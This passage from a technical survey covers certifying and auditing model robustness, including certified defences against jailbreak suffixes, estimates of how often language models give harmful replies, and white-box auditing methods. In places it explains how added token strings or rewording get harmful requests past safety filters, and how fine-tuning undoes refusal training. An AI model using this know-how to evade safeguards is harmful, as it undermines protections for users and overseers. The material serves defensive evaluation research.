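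Salman and colleagues also tested the commercial services of Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai. They used 100 ImageNet images, with 100 noisy copies of each and $\sigma = 0.25$, and took the label with the highest confidence as the service's answer. They report the results as curves, without exact percentages. The wrapper certified more images with either type of denoiser than without one, and denoisers trained with surrogates generally did best. With 100 copies and an error probability of 0.001, no radius could exceed 0.375, so these tests can't show how the services would do at the radius of 0.5 used in the ImageNet comparison. On Azure, 1,000 copies per image gave better certificates than 100.

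Training a denoiser takes images like those the classifier learned from, and an outsider may have few of them. Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty (2022), in *DE-CROP*, used only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. From each original image they made two more, one altered just enough to change the classifier's label and another whose scores lie between those of the original and the altered image. They then trained the denoiser to keep the classifier's internal features for the cleaned images close to those for the originals. At radius 0.25, DE-CROP raised certified accuracy to 27.2%, from 9.2% with standard techniques against overfitting. At radius 0.5, DE-CROP reached only 9.2%. For a model available only through queries, they trained a copy on its answers and used the copy's gradients, with a small loss in performance.

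Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, made this training unnecessary. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined a public diffusion model with an unmodified classifier. They found the stage of the diffusion process that matched the smoothing noise and removed the noise in one step, because running the whole process was slower and made the classifier less accurate. On 1,000 ImageNet images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each, they reached a certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5.

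| Wrapper on ImageNet | Access to the classifier | Correct on unaltered images | Certified at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser (Salman and colleagues) | Queries | 12% | 4% |
| Denoiser trained on surrogates (Salman and colleagues) | Queries | 56% | 31% |
| Denoiser trained on the classifier (Salman and colleagues) | Gradients | 60% | 33% |
| Diffusion denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) | Queries | 82.8% | 71.1% |

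The jump from 31% to 71.1% comes partly from the denoiser and partly from the much stronger classifier that Carlini and colleagues used. The wrapper lowers that classifier's accuracy on unaltered images by about six percentage points, from 88.6%. The advantage disappears at large distances. At radius 3 they certified 13.1%, while the best earlier method, which relied on specially trained classifiers, reached 23.4%.

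Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, report 74% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. They search for noise that the denoiser removes poorly and fine-tune the classifier on the resulting images, so their method needs the weights. When they ran the method of Carlini and colleagues with a smaller classifier, it certified 62%. Both figures come from only 100 images, so the 74% is not clearly better than the 71.1%, which a query-only auditor could obtain from a classifier of the same quality.

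If an API returns embeddings, the embeddings themselves can be certified. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) averages an image encoder's features over 10,000 noisy copies of the image and certifies that the averaged features stay similar to the original features when the image changes. This guarantee can cover several later uses of the same embedding, but it requires grey-box access.

### What the API must do for the proof to hold

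The theorem allows the underlying classifier to be any function, even a random one. The API can therefore use filters, route queries between models or round pixel values, provided that it applies the same rule to every query. Three conditions remain, and an auditor can at least partly test each one.

**The model must stay fixed.** If the provider updates the model partway through the audit, the votes come from a mixture of two models. To detect an update, the auditor can save a few hundred noisy copies and resend them during and after the audit. If the API is deterministic, any changed label reveals an update. If its answers vary by chance, the auditor has to compare vote shares instead. The certificate also stops applying if the provider updates the model after the audit.

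**The votes must be independent.** The auditor controls the noise and must draw it afresh for each copy. The API's answers must also not depend on earlier queries. If the service reused a stored answer for near-identical images, a single answer could be counted as 100,000 votes. Identical confidence scores for visibly different copies would be a warning sign. The auditor can also send new copies in random order, mixed with other images and from a second account, and check that the vote share stays about the same.

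**The API accepts noisy images.** An error message or refusal has to count as a vote against the winning label, because refusals may depend on the noise, in which case the remaining copies don't represent the full noise distribution. Suppose the API refuses 10 of 100 copies and gives the other 90 the same label. An auditor who drops the refusals would calculate a radius of 0.36, but the correct radius is 0.19. Denoising the copies locally makes refusals less likely, because the API then receives images that look more like ordinary photographs.

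These checks would not expose a provider that recognized the audit and answered its queries with a different model.

### Smoothing a model that answers in text

Voting needs a fixed list of labels, but a chat model returns free text. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds an oracle, a classifier that sorts each reply into a class such as harmful or harmless, and counts the replies in each class. The certificate covers changes to an image that accompanies the prompt, but not changes to the prompt's words. The oracle's mistakes also affect the certificate, because a harmful reply labeled harmless counts as a harmless vote. According to the paper, the usual tens or hundreds of thousands of samples per input are impractical for large models.

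Gaussian noise cannot be added to words, so methods for text delete or replace pieces of the prompt. SAFER, the word-substitution method from the first section, randomly replaces words with similar ones and takes a majority vote over the model's outputs. *CluCERT* (2025) groups altered prompts by meaning to filter them, and extends smoothing to mathematical word problems. For word problems, the allowed changes must be chosen carefully, since replacing "seven" with "eight" should change the answer.

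### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, certify a filter that screens prompts before a language model answers. Attackers can often get a harmful request past such safeguards by adding a string of apparently meaningless tokens. Their method, erase-and-check, removes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, up to a limit $d$, and runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. It labels the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of them.

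If an attacker adds 15 tokens to a harmful request and $d$ is 20, the fifteenth erasure restores the original request, which the filter flags. This proof involves no noise, and the filter can be a model behind an API.

The guarantee has three limits:

- It applies only to requests that the filter flags in their original form. On a standard set of harmful prompts, this was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a smaller model that Kumar and colleagues had trained for the task.
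- It covers added tokens, so an attacker who rewords the request is outside it.
- It does not protect harmless prompts from false alarms. A filter that flagged everything would have a certified accuracy of 100%, so the accuracy on safe prompts matters just as much. With $d = 20$, this was 97% for Llama 2 and 98% for DistilBERT.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a suffix of up to 20 tokens, 21 checks are enough. If a block of up to 20 tokens can be anywhere in a prompt of 100 tokens, the number rises to about 1,800. If the attacker can scatter tokens throughout the prompt, even three added tokens require about 167,000 checks.

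### Voting over changed tokens

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, smooth safety detectors by replacing or masking random tokens. Their proof uses the same reasoning as the Gaussian one. Each possible altered text has one probability when the noise is applied to the original prompt and another when it is applied to the attacked prompt. The worst detector consistent with the votes labels texts "harmful" if they are likely under the original prompt but unlikely under the attacked one. Finding this detector is a knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most favourable items that fit within a limited capacity.

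For a detector built on GPT-4o, the average certified radius was 2.02 token substitutions anywhere in the prompt. A Llama-3-8B detector reached 6.41, but only for substitutions within a padded region at the end. Certificates this small do not cover most realistic attacks, because attackers commonly add around 20 tokens.

Testing these defences with attacks is also unreliable. When Chen and colleagues ran a strong white-box attack with a 20-token suffix, models with randomized defences still refused 62–88% of harmful requests. They doubt that the defences are this robust, because 20 tokens can turn a request for instructions into a request for a warning. They think the randomness hinders the attack's search, so the attack misses failures.

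### SmoothLLM and its assumption

SmoothLLM makes random character changes to several copies of a prompt, gives each to the language model and follows the majority on whether the attack succeeded. Its certificate, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states it, gives the probability that the defence works:

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t} a^t (1-a)^{N-t}$$

Here $N$ is the number of copies and $a$ is the chance that the random changes disable the attack in one copy. With $N = 10$ and $a = 0.8$, the defence works 99.4% of the time.

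Calculating $a$ requires assuming that the attacker's suffix is $k$-unstable, meaning that changing $k$ or more of its characters always disables it. An auditor can't verify this for suffixes that nobody has written yet. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) describes the assumption as too strict and allows a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the changed copies to still succeed. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 in the example, $a$ falls to 0.72 and the defence works at least 96.6% of the time.

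The relaxed version is more realistic, but it still requires estimating $\varepsilon$ from known attacks. A suffix written in plain English may still work after several of its characters are changed, and an attacker who knows about SmoothLLM has a strong incentive to write one.

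## Estimating failure rates from queries

Smoothing certifies a wrapper around the model, but most users send their inputs straight to the API. An auditor can bound the unwrapped model's failure rate over a stated distribution of inputs. Factories use the same calculation to judge a batch of parts from a random sample.

### Planning the draws

The auditor settles four things before sending the first query:

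1. The input distribution, such as one photograph rotated by a random angle, or requests drawn at random from a product's logs.
2. The failure test. For a classifier this can be a changed label. For a chat model, a person or a second model has to decide whether a reply counts as a failure.
3. The tolerated failure rate.
4. The confidence, usually 95% or 99%.

The auditor then draws inputs independently, counts the failures and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate. The model's answers may vary by chance, as long as earlier queries don't affect later ones. If the distribution covers many photographs, the bound applies to the average failure rate across them. A model that always fails on one photograph in 2,000 and never on the others has a failure rate of 0.05%, so a low rate doesn't show that the model is reliable on any particular photograph.

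### The exact binomial bound

If the true failure rate is $p$, the number of failures in $n$ independent draws follows a binomial distribution. After $k$ failures, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

With no failures this reduces to $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. A few failures raise the bound, but they don't ruin the audit:

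| Failures in $n$ draws | 95% upper bound | Draws needed to show a rate below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 17.0 / n | 17.0 million |

At ten queries a second, three million draws take about three and a half days. They must also contain no failures, which takes some luck even with a good model. If the true failure rate is one in two million, this happens only 22% of the time. At one in ten million, it happens 74% of the time. An auditor who expects a rate close to the limit should therefore plan a larger sample and allow for several failures.

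Such a bound can be correct even when the claim of robustness is false, as it is for the two-ReLU network at $e = 0.501$. The network returns B wherever $x_2$ is negative, in a strip along the bottom edge that makes up about 0.1% of the square. A thousand uniform queries miss the strip 37% of the time, and the auditor would then report, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most 0.3%. The true rate is below that bound, but a single query at $(1, -0.001)$ returns B. A larger sample can still miss a thinner strip. At $e = 0.500001$ the failing share is about one in a million, and three million queries miss it 5% of the time.

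### Stopping early

The exact bound holds only if the auditor fixes the number of draws $n$ in advance. Suppose an audit must show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Either 59 draws with no failures or 93 draws with at most one is enough. An auditor might plan 59 draws, see one failure and extend the audit to 93. If the model's true rate is exactly 5%, either plan alone passes it slightly less than 5% of the time, but allowing the extension raises that to 7.5%, and each further extension raises it more.

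Adaptive methods allow for this. PRoA, the method of Zhang et al., recalculates its estimate as the draws come in and stops once the estimate is clearly on one side of the tolerated rate. Its margin of error after $n$ draws is

$$\varepsilon(n) = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \ln(\log_{1.1} n + 1) + \ln(24/\delta)/1.8}{n}}$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted error probability. This margin is valid whenever the auditor stops. The price is high when failures are rare. With a tolerated rate of 5% and $\delta = 10^{-10}$, a setting that Zhang et al. used on ImageNet, PRoA needs about 6,900 draws even if none of them fails. An exact binomial test planned in advance needs 449. Most of the difference arises because PRoA's formula allows as much random variation for a rate near zero as for a rate of 50%.

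PRoA makes no assumption about the network, but it uses output probabilities. It counts a draw as a failure if any class's probability changes by at least half the gap between the top two classes. This catches every changed label but also some harmless changes. If the probabilities start at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, half the gap is 0.15. An altered image that scores 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would count as a failure, although the model gives the same label with a higher probability. An auditor who gets only labels can count changed labels instead, using the same stopping rule, and would count fewer false failures.

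One of PRoA's tests resized small photographs by up to 30%. In a grid search over sizes, an ordinarily trained classifier was correct at every size tried for 45.4% of the images, while PRoA certified 67.1% at the 5% tolerance. Even allowing for images that the classifier got wrong before any resizing, PRoA must have certified many images for which the grid search found a failure.

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that tests whether a model's failure rate is below a threshold $\theta$, using only the model's labels on independently drawn inputs. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, it returns "yes" if the rate is at most $\theta$ and "no" if the rate is above $\theta + \eta$. If the rate is between the two, it may return either answer. PROVERO first tests hypotheses far from the threshold, which take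 few draws, and tests closer ones only if the earlier results are inconclusive.

In the paper's example, $\theta$ is 10%, $\eta$ is 0.1% and the true rate is 30%. PROVERO needs 4,246 draws to answer "no", compared with more than 55 million for a fixed sample based on Chernoff bounds, which are general-purpose limits on how far a sample average strays from the true value. This comparison overstates PROVERO's advantage, because an exact binomial test would need only about two million draws. Still, stopping early clearly reduces the number of draws when the rate is far from the threshold.

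PROVERO is less useful when failures are rare. In tests on networks that classify handwritten digits, with $\theta = 0.0001$, $\eta = 0.001$ and 99% confidence, it took 80,424 draws per image on average. A binomial test that passes the model on four or fewer failures in 10,550 draws gives the same two guarantees. A "yes" under these settings rules out only failure rates above 0.0011, which is eleven times the threshold $\theta$.

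Baluta and colleagues propose using the failure rate to compare how robust networks are. They define adversarial hardness as the largest distance at which PROVERO still reports a failure rate below one in a thousand. For each of 38 networks, they used 25 images to calculate the correlation between adversarial hardness and the distance at which projected gradient descent succeeded. The average correlation was 0.86. This supports using adversarial hardness to rank images by how easily an attack changes their label, but it doesn't yet show that the measure ranks networks correctly, which an auditor comparing two models would need.

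### Using near misses

Counting failures ignores how close each passing draw came to failing. If the API returns scores or probabilities, some methods use the near misses to estimate failure rates far below $3/n$.

Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, bound the failure rate of the original model, not a smoothed version. Let $Z$ be the largest change in any class's probability and $d$ half the gap between the top two classes, as in PRoA. The label can change only if $Z \geq d$, and for every positive $t$

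$$\Pr[Z \geq d] \leq \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]}{e^{td}}$$

The auditor doesn't know the expectation on the right and has to replace it with a sample average, which may be too low. CC-Cert therefore computes 30 bounds from 200 draws each, takes the highest and divides it by 0.9. The chance that the result is still too low is less than

$$\left(1 + \frac{200 \times 0.1^2}{C^2}\right)^{-30}$$

where $C$ is the standard deviation of $e^{tZ}$ divided by its mean. The theorem assumes that $C$ is about 1, in which case the chance is below $10^{-14}$. If $C$ is 10, the formula permits an error 55% of the time.

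Rare, abrupt failures make $C$ large, and the auditor may see no sign of them. Suppose $d$ is 0.3 and $Z$ is 0.1 in all 6,000 draws. With the largest value of $t$ that Pautov and colleagues allow, 10,000, the bound is effectively zero. But there is a 55% chance that 6,000 draws would all miss a failing region that holds 0.01% of the altered images. The binomial bound from the same draws is 0.05%, and it needs no assumption about $C$.

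Multilevel splitting, which Webb and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2019, finds rare failures in stages. The auditor might draw 1,000 inputs and keep the 100 with the lowest margins. The auditor then generates 1,000 new inputs by randomly moving those 100 within the perturbation set, rejecting any move that raises the margin above that stage's cutoff. The stages continue until the cutoff falls to zero, and the failure rate is roughly the product of the shares kept at each stage.

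In the two-ReLU network at $e = 0.501$, margins are below 0.198 in one tenth of the square. They are below 0.018 in one tenth of that region, and a third stage brings the limit almost exactly to zero. Multiplying the three tenths gives the correct failure rate, 0.1%. For a failure rate of one in a billion, nine stages with 20 moves per input would take about 180,000 queries, whereas a binomial bound would take three billion.

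The method needs scores, because labels alone don't show which inputs came closest to failing. It also needs the margin to fall gradually as inputs get closer to a failure. If the model fails in an isolated spot surrounded by high margins, the search will probably move towards other parts of the set and report a rate that is too low. Baluta and colleagues note that the method of Webb and colleagues, unlike PROVERO, doesn't provide a guarantee at a confidence level the user chooses.

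### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction is based on ranks. If an auditor draws 999 inputs and then one more, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to have the lowest margin, so the probability that the last one does is 1 in 1,000. This holds for any network, as long as the draws are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

That probability is an average over all the samples the auditor might have drawn. For the sample actually drawn, the share of inputs with a margin below the lowest one observed could be larger than 0.1%. With 95% confidence it is below 0.3%, which is the same as the binomial bound, so conformal methods add nothing to a plain pass-or-fail count.

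They are more useful for bounding the outputs themselves. The auditor can report a range for every class score that contains the scores of, say, 99.9% of draws. Bound propagation produces ranges that look the same but cover every input. NNV uses conformal prediction for larger networks. This probably explains its false results on CIFAR-100, because a conformal statement about most draws can be true even when the network has a counterexample.

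### Probabilities and estimates from the weights

A failure rate is not a certificate, even when the weights are used to bound it. *PROVEN* starts with the linear lower bound on the margin that CROWN calculates from the weights. If the inputs follow a known distribution, it is usually easy to calculate or bound the probability that this linear function is positive, and the true margin is positive at least as often.

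The two-ReLU network at $e = 0.45$ makes a good example, because linear relaxation failed to certify it there. The linear bound is

$$m \ \geq\ \tfrac{1}{9}(2x_1 + 16x_2 - 2.8)$$

which is negative only in a small triangle at the corner $(0.55, 0.05)$. The triangle covers 1/64 of the square, so under uniform noise the failure rate is at most 1.6%. The true rate is zero. This bound uses no queries and carries no sampling error, but it still tolerates failures in the triangle and depends on the noise being uniform. The linear bound also holds only inside the square. For noise without a limit, such as Gaussian noise, the auditor has to add the probability of landing outside.

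Requiring the prediction to hold with probability 99.99% instead of always increased the distance the paper could certify by up to 78.9% for small networks and 32.8% for large ones. The 99.99% is the share of noisy inputs on which the prediction holds, though the paper calls it a "confidence level".

CLEVER, the score based on sampled gradients, also needs white-box access, and its result is weaker still. It takes the largest gradient in each batch of random points and fits a distribution from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to these values. CLEVER then uses the upper end of the fitted distribution as the Lipschitz constant to calculate a safe distance.

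This distance has no error probability, and masked gradients can make it too high, as Goodfellow showed in 2018. For a network that rounds its scores, CLEVER would estimate an unlimited safe distance because it would estimate a constant of zero. An auditor with the weights would do better to report a CROWN bound, even a small one.

### Confidence intervals for language models

In research on language models, "certification" sometimes means a confidence interval over a distribution of prompts. To certify knowledge, an auditor generates questions from a database of facts, with random wording and distracting details, and counts the correct answers. If the model answers 200 of 250 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from about 75% to 85%. To certify a lack of bias, the auditor sends sets of prompts that differ only in the group of people they mention, adds random text in front, and counts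 the sets in which the replies treat the groups differently.

These audits need only queries and a way of judging the replies. The interval estimates the failure rate on prompts that the generator produces, and a different generator could give a different rate. Calling the result a certificate suggests that it covers every prompt, which the method doesn't claim.

A chat model also chooses its replies at random, so each prompt has a failure rate of its own. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent five open models 313 harmful requests without any attempt to disguise them. They took one reply per request with the randomness turned off, then 10,000 random replies:

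| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply | At least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged the replies, and at this scale even its rare mistakes matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge wrongly flags replies less often than that, at least for Olmo. Missed harmful replies lower the measured failure rate, so if a judge catches only 80% of them, the auditor has to divide the upper bound by 0.8.

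Taking 10,000 replies to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's activations to make harmful replies more common, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the judge finds reply $x_i$ harmful and 0 otherwise. If 100 of 500 replies are harmful, and each of those 100 is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original, the estimated rate is 0.02%. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

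The method needs the weights, and it gives an estimate without an upper bound. If the original model has a kind of harmful reply that the unsafe version rarely produces, most samples will contain none, and the estimate will usually be too low. Comparison with ordinary sampling can't rule out this error for very low rates. Even ten harmful replies in 10,000 leave a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%, and the method reports rates as low as $5 \times 10^{-12}$, which ordinary sampling can't check in practice.

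Small changes to a prompt can also greatly change its failure rate. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. Phi-4's estimated failure rate was about one in a million for one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for the worst rewrite, "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" A low rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the rate is low for other wordings of the same request.

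### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means a thousand failures a day. No developer can test a billion queries in advance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the worst query of a large deployment from a much smaller test.

They first measure each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. With $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$ and $S(\psi)$ the share of queries that score above $\psi$, extreme value theory suggests that for high scores

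$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The method fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores and extends the line. Suppose the top 1% of queries have probabilities of at least 0.001 and the top 0.1% have at least 0.01. The base-10 logarithm of $p$ has then gone from $-3$ to $-2$, shrinking in magnitude by a third. The line predicts that it will shrink by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst query in 10,000 should therefore have a probability of about 0.05, and the worst in 100,000 about 0.13.

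For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries.

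Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which requires token probabilities that many APIs no longer return. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku needed only the model's replies. It sampled 100, and sometimes 500, replies to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

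An auditor can use such a forecast to decide where to test further, but not as an upper bound. It has no confidence interval, and it was tested only on deployments up to about a thousand times as large as the evaluation. Extending the line to billions of queries assumes that the line stays straight. The forecast also assumes that evaluation queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

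Angell and colleagues tried a related forecast on their 7,725 rewritten requests, using 30% of them to predict the worst of the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the split was random, so almost every request in the remaining 70% had other versions of itself in the 30%, whereas real users will also ask about things that nobody tested.

### Attackers and ordinary faults

The obvious objection to a failure rate is that an attacker doesn't draw inputs from the auditor's distribution. Suppose the inputs a system receives follow another distribution, under which no input is more than $r$ times as likely as it was in the audit. Then

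$$\text{failure rate in use} \ \leq\ r \times \text{failure rate in the audit}$$

If $r$ is 10, an audited bound of 0.3% becomes 3%, which may still be acceptable. In the two-ReLU network at $e = 0.501$, an attacker who sends only inputs from the failing strip makes them about 1,000 times as likely as they were in the audit. The bound then exceeds 100% and is useless. In high dimensions, the failing share of inputs can be so small that no audit would help. Even an attacker who can only guess at random has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts if the failure rate is 0.1%.

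Baluta and colleagues answer the objection in two ways. They point out that a smoothed classifier's output depends on how many nearby inputs fail, not on how close the nearest failure is. This is true but applies only to systems that use smoothing. They also argue that the failure rate is easy to measure, whereas the nearest failure is hard to find because new attacks keep improving on old ones. Ease of measurement is a practical advantage, but it doesn't make the rate relevant to a system under attack.

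Failure rates are useful because many systems face faults that no attacker causes. Wang and colleagues describe a German specification, DIN SPEC 92001-2, that separates robustness against deliberate attacks from robustness against corrupted data, such as noisy or distorted images. For corrupted data, the failure rate is the right quantity because it measures how often an operator should expect trouble. Zhang et al. compare this to wireless networks, where engineers accept that some messages get lost and set a limit on how many.

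The tolerated rate still has to suit the use. Zhang et al. chose 5% for all their tests and call it widely accepted. At that rate, a model processing ten images a second from a car camera, each with its own random distortion, would fail every two seconds on average. The test distribution also has to match the use. Zhang et al. rotated images by up to 35 degrees in either direction, but a camera fixed to a car may rarely tilt by more than two or three. If every angle the camera meets lies within 3 degrees and all are equally likely, $r$ is about 12, and a bound of 5% allows a failure rate of up to 58% in use. An auditor who first measured the tilt on real roads and drew the rotations from those measurements could report a bound on the failure rate on those roads.

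## Auditing a language model through its internals

A failure rate applies to a stated distribution of inputs, and nobody can state the distribution of everything people will ask a language model. A certificate does not need a distribution, but verifiers have so far worked only on very small transformers, and the certificates available for text cover limited changes to a prompt. Many questions about language models, such as whether a model conceals an objective or judges loan applicants by gender, also have no perturbation set because they are not about small changes to one input.

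Auditors with access to a model's weights examine its computation for signs of failure. They alter activations, read information from them, train the model further, or use gradients to search for failures. These methods can find failures that queries miss and can provide evidence for or against a suspected failure, but they don't produce certificates.

### What each method adds to querying

**Gradient-guided search** looks for prompts that make the model fail. It needs far fewer runs of the model than testing word replacements by query, and it finds different failures. Casper and colleagues note that gradient methods for language models tend to produce unreadable strings, while many query-based methods produce natural sentences. A human tester would hardly ever type the unreadable strings, so an auditor who uses only one kind of search will probably miss failures the other would find.

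**Perturbing activations** allows small changes, which are impossible with words. Activations are numbers, so a latent space attack can follow the gradient directly to look for internal states that lead to a bad answer. In the two-ReLU network at $(1, 0.5)$, with changes of up to 0.3, the score for A lies between 0.9 and 2.1 and the score for B between 0 and 1.1. An attack that may set both scores anywhere in those ranges finds a failure when A scores 0.9 and B wins with 1.1. But only the input $(1, -0.1)$ produces that pair of scores, and it lies outside the perturbation set, so the failure is a false alarm. If the ranges had contained no failure, the perturbation set could not have contained one either. This is why Casper and colleagues expect resistance to latent attacks to support stronger assurances than resistance to ordinary ones, although a failed attack does not prove that the model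 is robust.

**Interpretability tools** are meant to show what information the model holds while it answers. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list, and the auditor tries to work out what each feature stands for. The logit lens applies the model's final step to an earlier layer, to show which words would be most likely if the model stopped there. An activation oracle is a second language model that describes activations in words. Any of these tools can suggest a hypothesis that an auditor would not have thought to test with queries.

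**Fine-tuning** can reveal abilities that a model has but does not normally show. Developers train models to withhold harmful knowledge, and Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid this training. If an ability comes back after a little training, the model probably already had it. The auditor must also rule out that the new examples taught the ability, for instance by giving the same training to a similar model that never had it. A positive result matters most if the weights might leak or if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model. It doesn't show that an ordinary user can bring out the ability with a prompt.

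### The case for internal access

An auditor with the weights can send every query that a black-box auditor can, and can do more. Casper and colleagues argue from this that internal access is worth having even when the public will only reach the model through an API. A black-box auditor's results depend on guessing which of an enormous number of inputs are relevant. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers on them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve these problems, because language models' explanations often don't match the reasoning that produced the answer.

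Casper and colleagues' strongest argument is that an account of how a model computes its answers could count against a failure that nobody has observed. Without further assumptions, a finite number of queries can show that failures exist but can't guarantee that there are none. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' views. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and check them for pandering. But if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had revealed conservative or liberal views, the model would have no information with which to pander to those views, even in conversations the auditor never tried.

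The claim about queries is correct, as the panda photograph showed earlier, but it does not establish that today's internal methods can supply the missing guarantee. Supplying it would require a complete account of the computation, and Casper and colleagues call scaling up such thorough analysis an open challenge. They also accept that some black-box attacks are competitive against language models, and they present white-box methods as a complement to them. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much internal access helps in practice.

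### Sensitivity auditing with steering vectors

A steering vector is a list of numbers that an auditor adds to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a concept. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) uses such vectors to measure how much a model's decisions depend on gender or race. In one task, a model judges whether a loan applicant is a good or bad credit risk, a decision that should not depend on the applicant's gender.

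To build the vector, the auditor starts with sentences that carry different amounts of gender information, some through pronouns and some through stereotyped traits or occupations. The sentences don't have to be about loans. The auditor scores each one by how strongly the model's output probabilities lean towards "female" or "male". The auditor then records the activations at each layer, subtracts the average for neutral sentences, and averages the results separately for female-leaning and male-leaning sentences, giving more weight to those with stronger scores. The difference between the two averages is a candidate vector for that layer. The auditor uses a second set of sentences to choose the best layer and set the vector's length, so that adding the whole vector corresponds to the strong end of the model's normal range.

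**Applying it.** The auditor removes gender from the loan application or marks it as unknown. Let $h$ be the application's activations at the chosen layer, $\bar{h}_0$ the neutral average, $v$ the steering vector and $\hat{v}$ the same vector scaled to length 1. The steered activations are

$$h' = h - \rho\,\hat{v} + \lambda v, \qquad \rho = (h - \bar{h}_0) \cdot \hat{v}$$

Subtracting $\rho\,\hat{v}$ removes any gender signal the application still carries, and adding $\lambda v$ then sets the signal to a chosen level, from fully masculine at $\lambda = -1$ to fully feminine at $\lambda = 1$. The model's remaining layers then run as usual.

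Suppose there are only two activations, with $\bar{h}_0 = (0, 0)$ and $v = (2, 0)$, and an application has $h = (0.5, 3)$. Then $\rho$ is 0.5, the neutral version is $(0, 3)$, the masculine extreme is $(-2, 3)$ and the feminine extreme is $(2, 3)$. If the remaining layers turn activations $(h_1, h_2)$ into a probability of bad credit of $0.3 - 0.02h_1 + 0.05h_2$, that probability is 49% for the masculine extreme, 45% for the neutral version and 41% for the feminine extreme.

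**Measuring the effect.** Cyberey and colleagues steer each application at eleven values of $\lambda$ and fit a straight line to the results. The slope is the model's sensitivity to the concept. In the small example, it is $-4$ percentage points per unit of $\lambda$. The model meets an invariance requirement if the average slope is between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, and the auditor has to justify the choice of $\epsilon$. The same test can check that a model depends on something it should, such as grades in university admissions.

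### What steering found

For comparison, Cyberey and colleagues ran a black-box test in which they stated each applicant's gender and subtracted the men's average from the women's. They used 1,000 applicant profiles and four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the results in percentage points. A negative number means the model rates men as bad risks more often than women.

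| Model | Gender stated in the prompt | Steering, first vector | Steering, second vector | First names given to one sex only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.82 | −4.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −0.93 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −1.17 | −1.78 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.10 | −3.66 | −2.15 | −1.84 |

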